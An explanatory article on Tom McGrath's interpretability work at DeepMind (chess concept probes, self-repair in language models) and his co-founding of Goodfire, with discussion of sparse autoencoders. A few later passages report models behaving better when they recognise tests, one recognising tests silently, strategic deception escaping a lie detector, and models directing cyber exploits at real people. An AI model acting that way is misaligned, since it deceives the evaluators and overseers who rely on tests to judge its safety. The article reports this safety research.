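# Tom McGrath's Move from Google DeepMind to Goodfire

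## Interpretability research at DeepMind, 2019 to 2023

Tom McGrath is an AI researcher who specialises in interpretability, the study of what a neural network represents and computes internally. He earned a doctorate in applied mathematics and statistics, joined the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and in 2024 co-founded the interpretability start-up Goodfire, where he is chief scientist. His summary of his DeepMind work on the website of MATS, a research-mentoring programme, covers 2019 to late 2023. It lists interpretability research on the chess program AlphaZero and on language models, and projects on training data, human feedback data and the evaluation of general-purpose agents.

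A neural network passes its input, such as a chess position written as a grid of numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The numbers the layers compute along the way are the network's activations.

A neural network learns its weights through training, which usually starts from random values. An example is run through the network, and the error in the output is measured. Calculus then gives the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that most increases the error, and the weights are moved a small step in the opposite direction. Repeating this a very large number of times is called gradient descent. It produces weights that work but doesn't show why they work, which interpretability research tries to explain. Mechanistic interpretability aims to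 explain the network's internal mechanisms.

Gradient descent needs a measure of error, which is a problem when nobody knows the right answers. Reinforcement learning uses a reward in place of right answers. The system acts until it wins or loses, and training makes the actions that led to wins more likely.

A probe, one of the simplest interpretability tools, is a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. McGrath's first big interpretability project at DeepMind used a great many probes.

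### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses both to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked on its own. Training then moves the network's outputs closer to the search's choices and the results of the games. Training uses no human games, so any human chess concepts in the network can't have come from imitation.

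*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which McGrath co-authored, searched for such concepts. It defines a concept as a function that takes a chess position and returns a number, such as how safe White's king is or how much material each side has. Many of the functions came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote its rules for evaluating positions by hand. A computer could therefore label as many positions as the probes needed.

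The researchers ran positions through the network and recorded the activations at each layer. They then fitted a linear probe:

predicted concept value = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations at one layer, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure penalised large weights, so that the probe would rely on few activations. For a numerical concept the measure of fit was r², calculated on positions that the probe had not seen:

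r² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. Repeating this for every layer and for many checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) shows which concepts become readable, where in the network, and when.

Testing the probes on unseen positions guards against memorisation. The scores in the map are also compared with two baselines. The earliest checkpoint, whose weights are still random, shows how much a probe can extract before any learning has happened, and the raw board input provides the second baseline. These comparisons matter because a probe can detect some concepts with almost no learning by AlphaZero. For example, the input marks where every piece stands, so a weighted count of the pieces is a linear function of the input, and a high score for material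 is weak evidence of what AlphaZero has learned.

The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, concludes that probes can accurately recover many human concepts from the trained network, although nothing in its training objective rewards human-like play. A related analysis used a handful of human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material was the main predictor early in training, and mobility and king safety became useful predictors later. The weights on the pieces settled close to the values that beginners learn from books, which are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

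The study also compared how opening choices changed over AlphaZero's training and over human history. Human experts once relied heavily on one of White's 20 legal first moves, advancing the king's pawn two squares, and have diversified since about 1700. AlphaZero started from near-random play and narrowed its choices, ending with roughly the mix that modern grandmasters use, according to a summary in the LessWrong discussion of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. Entropy, the standard measure of how evenly choices are spread, rose for humans and fell for AlphaZero. AlphaZero's opening play changed fastest at about the time when many of the human concepts became readable, which the journal version interprets as a sign of a critical period in training.

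Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, provided a check that didn't use probes. He studied games between successive checkpoints and described what the stronger one did better. The version from 16,000 training steps misjudged material in complicated positions, and the version from 32,000 steps beat it for that reason. Kramnik attributed the improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps mainly to a better understanding of king safety, and the improvement between 64,000 and 128,000 to a better sense of which attacks would succeed. This is one expert's reading, but it gives much the same order as the regressions, with material learned before subtler concepts.

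These probing results don't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts to choose moves, because a probe only finds correlations. A probe might predict king safety well because the activations encode something that usually goes along with it, such as whether the queens are still on the board. Or the probe itself might compute the concept, since a regression on thousands of activations can combine information that the network never combines. Even a concept that the network does compute could have no influence on the move. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the move changes too.

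McGrath was fairly modest about the paper at the time. In comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, he described it as "more meta-interpretability in a sense", meaning a study of whether interpretability should be possible in principle, and referred readers to its section on the fundamental and practical problems with probing. He wanted to try interpretability ideas in harder domains than usual. An outside reader, writing in the Alignment Forum post *[Linkpost] Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, became moderately more optimistic about interpretability in general but worried about the hand-coded concepts. Stockfish can define king safety in chess, but most domains have no equivalent, and it's hard to see how one would write a function for a concept like honesty.

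The paper included a first attempt to work without labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits activations into a small number of additive patterns. Human readers could make sense of several of these patterns. The next chess study focused mainly on label-free discovery.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had found

Such probes can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead looked for ideas that shape AlphaZero's play and that human players lack. McGrath was a co-author, and his listed affiliation had changed from Google DeepMind to Goodfire by the time the journal version came out.

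The researchers first had to decide which layers to search, so they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, out of a possible 16,384. The layer that produces the move probabilities showed a similar but smaller gap. These differences of 3 to 5% suggested which layers might represent something absent from human games, though they didn't prove that AlphaZero had superhuman ideas.

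They then picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart in Elo rating, disagreed about the best move. Something learned late in training makes a difference in these positions. For each one, the search tree contains the continuation AlphaZero chose and some inferior ones it rejected. The researchers looked for a vector v, a direction in activation space, such that v · z is higher at each move along the chosen line than along the rejected lines. Among the vectors that satisfied this, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most entries at zero. For plans meant to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

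Most of the vectors this produces are junk, apply to only one position, or represent something players already know, so the candidates went through two filters.

For the teachability filter, the researchers chose as a student an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained the student on example positions for the concept and tested it on new ones. To separate learning the concept from getting better at chess in general, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the novelty filter, the researchers tested whether directions drawn from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the vector better than directions drawn from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of a thousand candidates, about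 17 would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took the human test. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly split between the first and last rounds. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, and the concepts have no names. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts come from the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

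| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published table lists +6 for the fourth player, which doesn't match the counts beside it.) Together, the four players went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%.

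In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke Black into a small pawn move, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move justifies the apparent waste of time because it weakens the cover around Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. The player who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles before study and two of four afterwards, and called one of the ideas in it "not natural".

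Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right for a study of four people. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because changes in whole puzzles that follow this pattern and average 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across 13 concepts. The gain may still be real, but it is much less certain than the reported error suggests.

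The grandmaster study also had no control group, whereas the experiment with early AlphaZero checkpoints included a control trained on random positions. Seeing a dozen strange solutions may prime a strong player to look for strange moves without teaching any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that world champions routinely look for non-obvious moves, so priming should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is plausible, but having a fifth and sixth player study random AlphaZero positions would have provided stronger evidence. Each player also saw different concepts, so there is no way to tell whether a player improved more because the concepts were easier or because the player learned faster.

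The project fits a research strategy that McGrath later said he had learned at DeepMind. In *Research projects I'm interested in*, a list of ideas on his site, he described the strategy as choosing a hard problem as a "forcing function" that makes you invent new techniques. His example was learning something new about protein folding from DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. He pursued a similar goal with other scientific models at Goodfire.

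### Language models that repair themselves

McGrath's other work at DeepMind was on language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Most are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score each possible next token.

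A standard way to study part of a neural network is to remove it and see what changes, which researchers call ablation. Neuroscientists have long done something similar with brain lesions. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested how far ablation can be trusted. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output from unrelated prompts and let the change affect the rest of the network.

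For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. This was surprising because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, when the researchers removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than it had before. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

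A second process also helped restore the leading answer's score. Some late MLP layers normally lower that score, but they lowered it less once an earlier layer had stopped raising it. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two processes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Researchers had earlier found similar backup behaviour in a much smaller model, GPT-2 Small, and suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjectured instead that gradient descent may sometimes break a component during training, in which case a spare would help.

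*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the repair to a mechanism in a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict another "love", because the word has already appeared. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers the score of a repeat, which makes "war" more likely. McGrath was again a co-author, this time listed as independent, with a note that he had done some of the work at Google DeepMind.

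To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers deleted everything the head did except copy suppression, then compared the model's predictions with those it made without the head's direct contribution. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect across a broad sample of web text. This was an unusually complete explanation of one component for 2023, though it leaves open exactly when, and how strongly, the head will act.

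This suppression helps explain self-repair. If a researcher removes the parts of the model that copy a word, there is nothing left to suppress, so the suppressing heads stop lowering that word's score and the damage looks smaller than it was. In a narrow test where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, this head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the repair. Other heads did much of the rest by taking over the copying themselves. Researchers continued to study self-repair after McGrath left DeepMind, and both *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cite the two papers.

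McGrath and colleagues use a toy case to show how ablation experiments can mislead. In it, one component produces an entire output, and a second produces the same output only if the first fails. Removing the first component changes nothing, which suggests that it is unimportant even though it produces the whole output in the intact network. In real networks the compensation is only partial, so ablation still picks up some signal, but that signal can be weakest for the components that matter most. A low ablation score is therefore not evidence that a component is inactive until someone has checked how the later layers responded to its removal.

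## Why McGrath left and chose a company, 2023 to 2024

McGrath left DeepMind in 2023. He was still excited about interpretability but "not quite sure what I wanted to do with that", he said a year later on the technology podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). He joined South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for technologists working out what to do next, and decided to try to make interpretability useful. He also wrote a document about building an interpretability business.

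Eric Ho and Dan Balsam came to the same idea from the start-up world. Ho had founded RippleMatch, an AI recruiting company, and Balsam was its founding engineer. After ChatGPT came out, Balsam led the effort to build language models into RippleMatch's product, and found them hard to engineer with because nobody could see why they behaved as they did. Both men became worried about the risks of AI, and they resigned within a week of each other in 2023. That December, *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (Ho, 2023) listed eleven kinds of company that might make AI safer. One was interpretability software, though Ho thought it was still early for the field.

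People in the interpretability community introduced the pair to McGrath, whose document contained many of the ideas they had been discussing. The three then founded Goodfire. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, dates the founding to June 2024.

Contrary Research also says McGrath left Google in March 2024, but he said on the podcast that he left in 2023, and his MATS profile gives the same year. The copy-suppression paper, which lists him as independent, also fits the earlier date. Contrary Research gives a single date for leaving Google and joining South Park Commons, so March 2024 may be when he joined South Park Commons.

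Goodfire announced its first significant funding on 15 August 2024, a $7 million seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, with South Park Commons among the other investors. In the announcement, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) promised tools that would let developers understand, edit and debug AI models, and compared the editing to brain surgery. The podcast interview came out two days later. Its host, Nathan Labenz, disclosed that he had invested a very small amount in the same round, so the interview was friendly, although he asked the founders for the sceptics' case.

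### The arguments for a company

McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that one of the great questions about interpretability is "What's it good for?" He expected the answer to be a great deal, and thought that starting a company was the best way to find out. Goodfire would release demonstrations, people would try to use them, and their difficulties would show where the research was lacking. This might reveal that a method that made for a good paper failed in use, or that another was already good enough to leave alone. He called this kind of feedback "contact with reality" and thought it was what set Goodfire apart.

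He also had reasons to expect the experiment to succeed. He spent the most time on the objection that some other method, such as fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples), might always beat interpretability in practice. McGrath thought this unlikely because the usual ways of training models on human feedback were effective but brittle. In an analogy he borrowed from a friend, farmers improved wheat for centuries by keeping the plants they liked, and genetic engineers can now change it directly.

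The analogy to genetic engineering shows what McGrath hoped for, but it depends on the point in dispute. Genetic engineering works because biologists know what many genes do, and nobody yet had comparable knowledge of a language model. McGrath acknowledged that he was not a neutral judge, saying he would be doing something else if he believed the sceptics.

Balsam made the financial case for a company. Interpretability on large models needs a lot of computing power, which Balsam said was why the seed round was so big. Goodfire was working on Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the 405-billion version was next. Balsam also wanted to make something people would pay for, as evidence that they valued it. When Labenz asked what customers were likely to buy, Balsam did not name a product but predicted that dozens of interpretability companies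 would serve regulators, auditors, developers and AI laboratories.

McGrath's argument depends on having users, but they don't have to be customers. A non-profit that gave its tools away would also learn where they failed. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project that helps researchers run interpretability experiments on large models, was already offering something similar, and Goodfire used its software. Balsam's argument about money does point towards a company, since venture capital can pay for computing on a scale that few donors will.

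Taking that money creates the problem Ho had raised in the December post of how to keep a company's mission in line with its profits. Ho's answer was to earn money, as far as possible, from the same work that served the mission. Goodfire is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a stated public benefit as well as to its shareholders. Ho had acknowledged that stronger safeguards might be preferable, but thought unusual governance would put off investors after OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023 and bring little benefit to organisations that posed little catastrophic risk themselves. That position is reasonable for a company that sells inspection tools, but weaker if the company helps decide what models learn.

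### Why 2024 looked like the moment

Interpretability researchers had long struggled to find concepts in single neurons, the obvious place to look, because most neurons didn't seem to stand for any one thing. McGrath's example was a neuron in an image model that responds to both car wheels and cat ears. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. He saw this as a clue as well as an obstacle. A neuron would be hopeless to interpret if it responded to everything, but responding to only two or three things suggests a code that somebody could crack.

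The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. The smallest Llama 3 model passes 4,096 numbers from layer to layer for each token, so it would have room for only 4,096 concepts if each needed a direction at right angles to all the others. But a space with that many dimensions has vastly more directions that are almost at right angles. A network can use these for extra concepts, which then interfere with each other, though only slightly as long as few are present at once.

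A toy case with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a network has only two activations and has to represent three concepts:

- chess = (1, 0)
- rivers = (−0.5, 0.87)
- taxes = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about rivers, with strength 2, gives the activations (−1, 1.74). The first activation also changes for chess and for taxes, so it's polysemantic, and you can learn little from it alone. The scheme fails if all three concepts appear together at equal strength, because they cancel out to (0, 0).

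A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover the list of concepts from the activations. It is a second, very wide network that translates the activations z into the strengths f of a large number of features, and then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths. One common version is:

f = max(0, W · z + b)

ẑ = D · f + c

loss = Σ(z − ẑ)² + λ Σ f

Training adjusts the numbers in W, b, D and c to make the loss as small as possible. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and ẑ is the rebuilt set of activations. The first part of the loss rewards accurate rebuilding. The second part charges for every feature in use, at a price λ, which pushes most strengths to zero. (Training has to hold the directions at a fixed length, or the SAE could dodge the charge by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions.)

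These two aims compete. Suppose an SAE has already found the three directions in the toy case, and λ is 0.1. Here are three ways it could describe the text about rivers, again with invented numbers:

| Strengths of chess, rivers, taxes | Rebuilding error | Charge for features | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0, 1.95, 0 | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

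The first two answers both rebuild the activations perfectly, and only the penalty favours the one that uses rivers alone. But the penalty also favours understating rivers slightly, as in the last row, so the answer with the lowest loss has a small error. The same trade-off applies to real SAEs, with thousands of activations and up to millions of features.

SAEs worked much better than most researchers had expected. Anthropic had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and in 2024 it let the public talk to a version with that feature turned up high. Researchers could also use language models to label features, which made it practical to examine many at once. McGrath compared the change to going from drawing single neurons under a microscope to sequencing genes en masse. Because Meta had released the Llama 3 models for anyone to download, a small company could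 do this work without training its own large model.

McGrath also thought that SAEs had given the field a number to improve, which it had lacked. Researchers could plot how much of a model's performance remained after the rebuilding against how many features were active, and compete to do better on both.

He was open about the costs. An SAE for a single layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama might have 3 billion parameters, and he saw no reason why it shouldn't have 12 billion, making it bigger than the model itself. A full set would mean training 96 SAEs, to cover the running total and the attention and MLP outputs at every layer, and he said "no one's bank account is that big."

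The model also gets worse when researchers replace its activations with the rebuilt ones. McGrath said the rebuilt activations recover roughly 95 per cent of the model's performance, depending on the details. AI companies spend heavily on improvements much smaller than the remaining loss, so nobody would want to deploy the altered model. The loss matters less to a researcher who only wants to read the features, since the original activations can stay in place.

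The theory behind this is now in dispute, including inside Goodfire. Nick Cammarata, who advised the company in 2024 and has since joined it, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the classic examples of superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many functions that seemed unrelated turned out to have developed from one concept. For instance, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

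If Cammarata is right, researchers can study many neurons directly and have less need for SAEs to untangle them. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the exact percentage depends on what counts as one job. The hypothesis is also about individual neurons, whereas Goodfire trained its first SAEs on the running total between layers. Still, the explanation McGrath relied on in 2024 was less secure than it seemed at the time.

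### Did it take a company?

McGrath's old team at DeepMind is a useful comparison because it also spent much of 2024 on SAEs but had no customers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that over the previous year the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks practical problems that bear on whether artificial general intelligence goes well. They were disappointed by progress on the more ambitious goal, and they listed self-repair, which McGrath had helped to document, among the remaining obstacles.

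They also regretted how they had measured their work on SAEs. They had tracked how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations from a few features, the kind of number McGrath had welcomed in 2024, but found it hard to say what an improvement meant. They learned far more from tasks with a clear result and wrote, using McGrath's own phrase, "Contact with reality is important!" After poor results on several of these tasks, they made SAEs a lower priority.

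Their leading example of practical work came from another laboratory, Anthropic. In tests before Claude Sonnet 4.5's release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better than this method.

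Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. It had mainly aimed to understand fully how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Anthropic also has real incidents to investigate, including cases where models directed cyber exploits at real people and systems.

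An earlier Anthropic project is an example of such work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

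McGrath seems to have been right that interpretability needed practical tests, but those tests didn't have to come from a company like Goodfire. DeepMind's team began to change course within months of Goodfire's launch, for its own reasons. A large laboratory also has demanding in-house users, such as the auditors who need to know whether a model is safe to release.

A specialist company has some advantages. Interpretability is one of several priorities at the big AI companies, while many academic groups and non-profits have much less money, according to *Goodfire the startup trying to decode how AI thinks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Goodfire can work on interpretability full time, serve organisations that have no interpretability team, and apply its methods to scientific models. Investors have been willing to fund this, and Goodfire announced a later round of $150 million in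 *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Its independence from the big laboratories is less certain, since OpenAI has held talks with it about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

In *AI safety needs startups*, Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes call revenue "a reality check". They argue that a grant-funded project can spend years on the wrong problem, whereas a company finds out when nobody buys its product. But they concede that markets are terrible at pricing safety. In *Should you start a for profit AI safety org*, a careers adviser recommends trying a non-profit first, because customers usually buy things to improve their own lives rather than the world.

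A sale is good evidence that a customer expects a tool to help with a problem they can see. It's much weaker evidence about safety, where the worst failures may be rare or hidden. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly writes that it should lie. The detector would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. It might also sell well, because customers might never learn of the lies it missed.

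Researchers can test for this more directly if they know the right answer in advance. In one experiment that Nanda and colleagues describe, a team trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Success is evidence that a method can uncover something hidden in a model, whether or not anyone would pay for the method.

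## What Goodfire has found inside trained models, 2024 to 2026

Goodfire's first products were a research preview and then Ember, an interface for programmers. Both let outsiders adjust features in open language models. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* describes the method for Llama-3-8B. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) shows which features are active in a text, and turning one up or down changes how the model behaves.

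The standard way to turn a feature up is to add some of its direction to the activations:

new z = z + (new strength − old strength) × d

Here z is the list of activations and d is the feature's direction. Steering leaves everything else in z unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, so it does less damage than replacing the activations with the SAE's version of them. It can still have side effects, as in the invented network with two activations, where chess is (1, 0) and rivers is (−0.5, 0.87). A text about chess gives (1, 0), and turning rivers up to strength 2 changes that to (0, 1.74). A later layer that detects chess from the first activation then no longer detects it, even though only rivers was turned up. Goodfire called its steering "precise" and "quantitative", which accurately describes the size of the change but may not describe its effects.

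In January 2025 Goodfire also released its SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and McGrath co-wrote the announcement. Ember has since become less prominent. By November 2026 the product menu on the company's website had entries for language models and life sciences but none for Ember, though customers may still be able to use it.

### Looking for science inside scientific models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Balsam and McGrath that seems to date from spring 2025, Balsam argued that narrowly superintelligent models already exist in some sciences. If a model predicts something better than scientists can, its features may hold clues to what it has learned. McGrath had worked on the same idea with AlphaZero.

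One of these projects was with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation which trained its Evo 2 model on DNA sequences. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* presents the genomics work as a real-world application of Goodfire's methods. Genomics is a convenient place to try an SAE because biologists have already mapped a lot of the genome, so researchers have some idea of what to expect. A feature that matches a known stretch of DNA is good evidence that the method works, but it isn't a discovery. A feature that matches nothing known might be new biology or an artefact of the SAE, and researchers can only find out which through further experiments. Balsam described the output of such methods as "candidate hypotheses", which seems right.

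The Alzheimer's project came closer to a discovery. Goodfire's partner Prima Mente had a model that predicted Alzheimer's diagnoses from cell-free DNA, the short fragments that cells shed into the blood. Goodfire found that the model based its predictions on the fragments' length, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview with McGrath and Balsam. McGrath credited the work to Balsam's team.

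A laboratory can measure fragment length without a neural network, so other researchers can test the idea on new patients. This matters because a model will use any difference between the two groups in its training data. If one clinic supplied most of the patients and another most of the healthy volunteers, a difference in how they stored blood could affect the fragments and look like a sign of disease. The podcast's introduction reasonably calls the result a suggestion for a new research direction, since looking inside the model can't establish more than that by itself.

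In another study, Goodfire researchers examined a language model's weights instead of its activations. They separated the weights used to memorise facts from those used for more general reasoning. When they removed the memorisation weights, the model got better at some reasoning tasks.

No outside science can be used to check this finding about neural networks, but it does at least come from an intervention, removing weights. McGrath found at DeepMind that later layers compensate for a deletion and hide its effect. That is less likely to be a problem here, because compensation is a poor explanation for a score that rises after a deletion. However, the improvement covered only some reasoning tasks, and a general assistant also needs to recall facts.

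### From directions to shapes

Goodfire's early tools depended on SAEs, and by the 2025 interview McGrath was talking at length about what SAEs miss. He described one gap between the model and the SAE's approximation of it, and another between a feature and the label someone gives it. If you steer a feature and the model behaves unexpectedly, the feature may be real but mislabeled.

McGrath called the usual method of labelling features "a little primitive". In this method, researchers show a language model texts in which a feature was active and ask it what the texts have in common. He said he would also steer the feature himself, look at what feeds into it, and trace its effects.

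SAEs approximated models less accurately than the usual figures suggested. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer of a language model usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This seems incompatible with McGrath's 2024 statement that rebuilt activations recover roughly 95 per cent of performance.

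Both can be true if the percentage compares the SAE with wiping out the layer's activations. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.0 when intact, 12.0 with the activations wiped and 2.5 with the SAE in place. The SAE has recovered 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95%. But an increase from 2.0 to 2.5 can undo much of the model's training, because even small improvements take a lot of compute late in training. One person replying to Bushnaq said that this scoring method gives "misleadingly big numbers", and Neel Nanda of DeepMind replied that nobody knew how to evaluate the quality of an SAE.

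Nanda's team at DeepMind then got poor results from SAEs on practical tasks and gave them lower priority. McGrath still wanted methods that could discover structure without being told what to look for, but he thought the field hadn't yet found its equivalent of the transformer. In the 2025 interview he said Goodfire couldn't productively spend a million dollars on a single training run for an interpretability tool. Balsam broadly agreed that the lack of better algorithms was the bottleneck, though he said existing tools were already useful to customers. These remarks weaken the case Balsam made in 2024, when he cited the cost of computing as a main reason to raise venture capital.

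The SAE's main assumption is that each feature is a direction in activation space. By March 2026 McGrath was stressing a different kind of structure. His example was a model whose activations move along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring, as the number they represent increases.

An SAE feature points from the origin towards one place on that curve. A feature for "about five" responds a little to three, more to four, most to five and less to six. Other features cover other stretches, so the SAE splits one curve into overlapping patches. The list of features doesn't show that these patches join up.

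The days of the week, which Labenz brought up in the interview, are easier to work through. Language models tend to place them roughly around a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the days are evenly spaced, 51.4 degrees apart. A feature pointing at Wednesday, with a threshold of 0.3, has strength:

f = max(0, cos(angle from Wednesday) − 0.3)

That gives 0.7 for Wednesday, 0.32 for Tuesday and Thursday, and 0 for the other four days. The SAE would need about seven such features to cover the week. Describing "the day after" takes seven rules with these features but only one on the circle, a turn of 51.4 degrees.

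McGrath admitted that treating the days as seven unrelated things would be "a perfectly legitimate way to describe the space", but objected that it leaves their regular arrangement unexplained. It also produces fragmentary accounts of how a model computes. Researchers can trace how a model adds 17 and 54, then trace another pair, but there are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. A real explanation of addition would cover all of them, which requires knowing the shape on which the numbers lie. The Alzheimer's model had a similar structure, in which activations moved along a continuous path as fragment length changed.

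He also had a practical reason. Someone who wants to change how a model handles weekdays would rather change all seven at once than correct each day separately as it appears in the training data.

### Back to single neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, McGrath's colleague at Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he asked why the field had needed SAEs. The usual answer was superposition, a view Cammarata had helped to establish.

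The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, much like the one McGrath described in 2024. Cammarata now says the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting on the essay. Another standard example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata found that no later neurons recovered the car from that combination, although researchers had assumed they did.

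The most informative evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after retraining with architectural improvements at the same size and on the same data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were why neurons are hard to interpret, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, their concepts became broader, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. This is a good test of the theory, although it used image models and depends on someone's judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

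Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. (These are shares of neuron poles, meaning that each neuron's positive and negative activations count separately.) In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable. Better tools explain part of the difference. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs when analyzed with a tool that looked only at the preceding text, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

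The choice of threshold also matters. The Titanic neuron activates weakly on stories of other voyages and on technologies of the period, such as steam engines, and whether those belong to the same function is subjective. Cammarata warns against taking the exact percentage too seriously.

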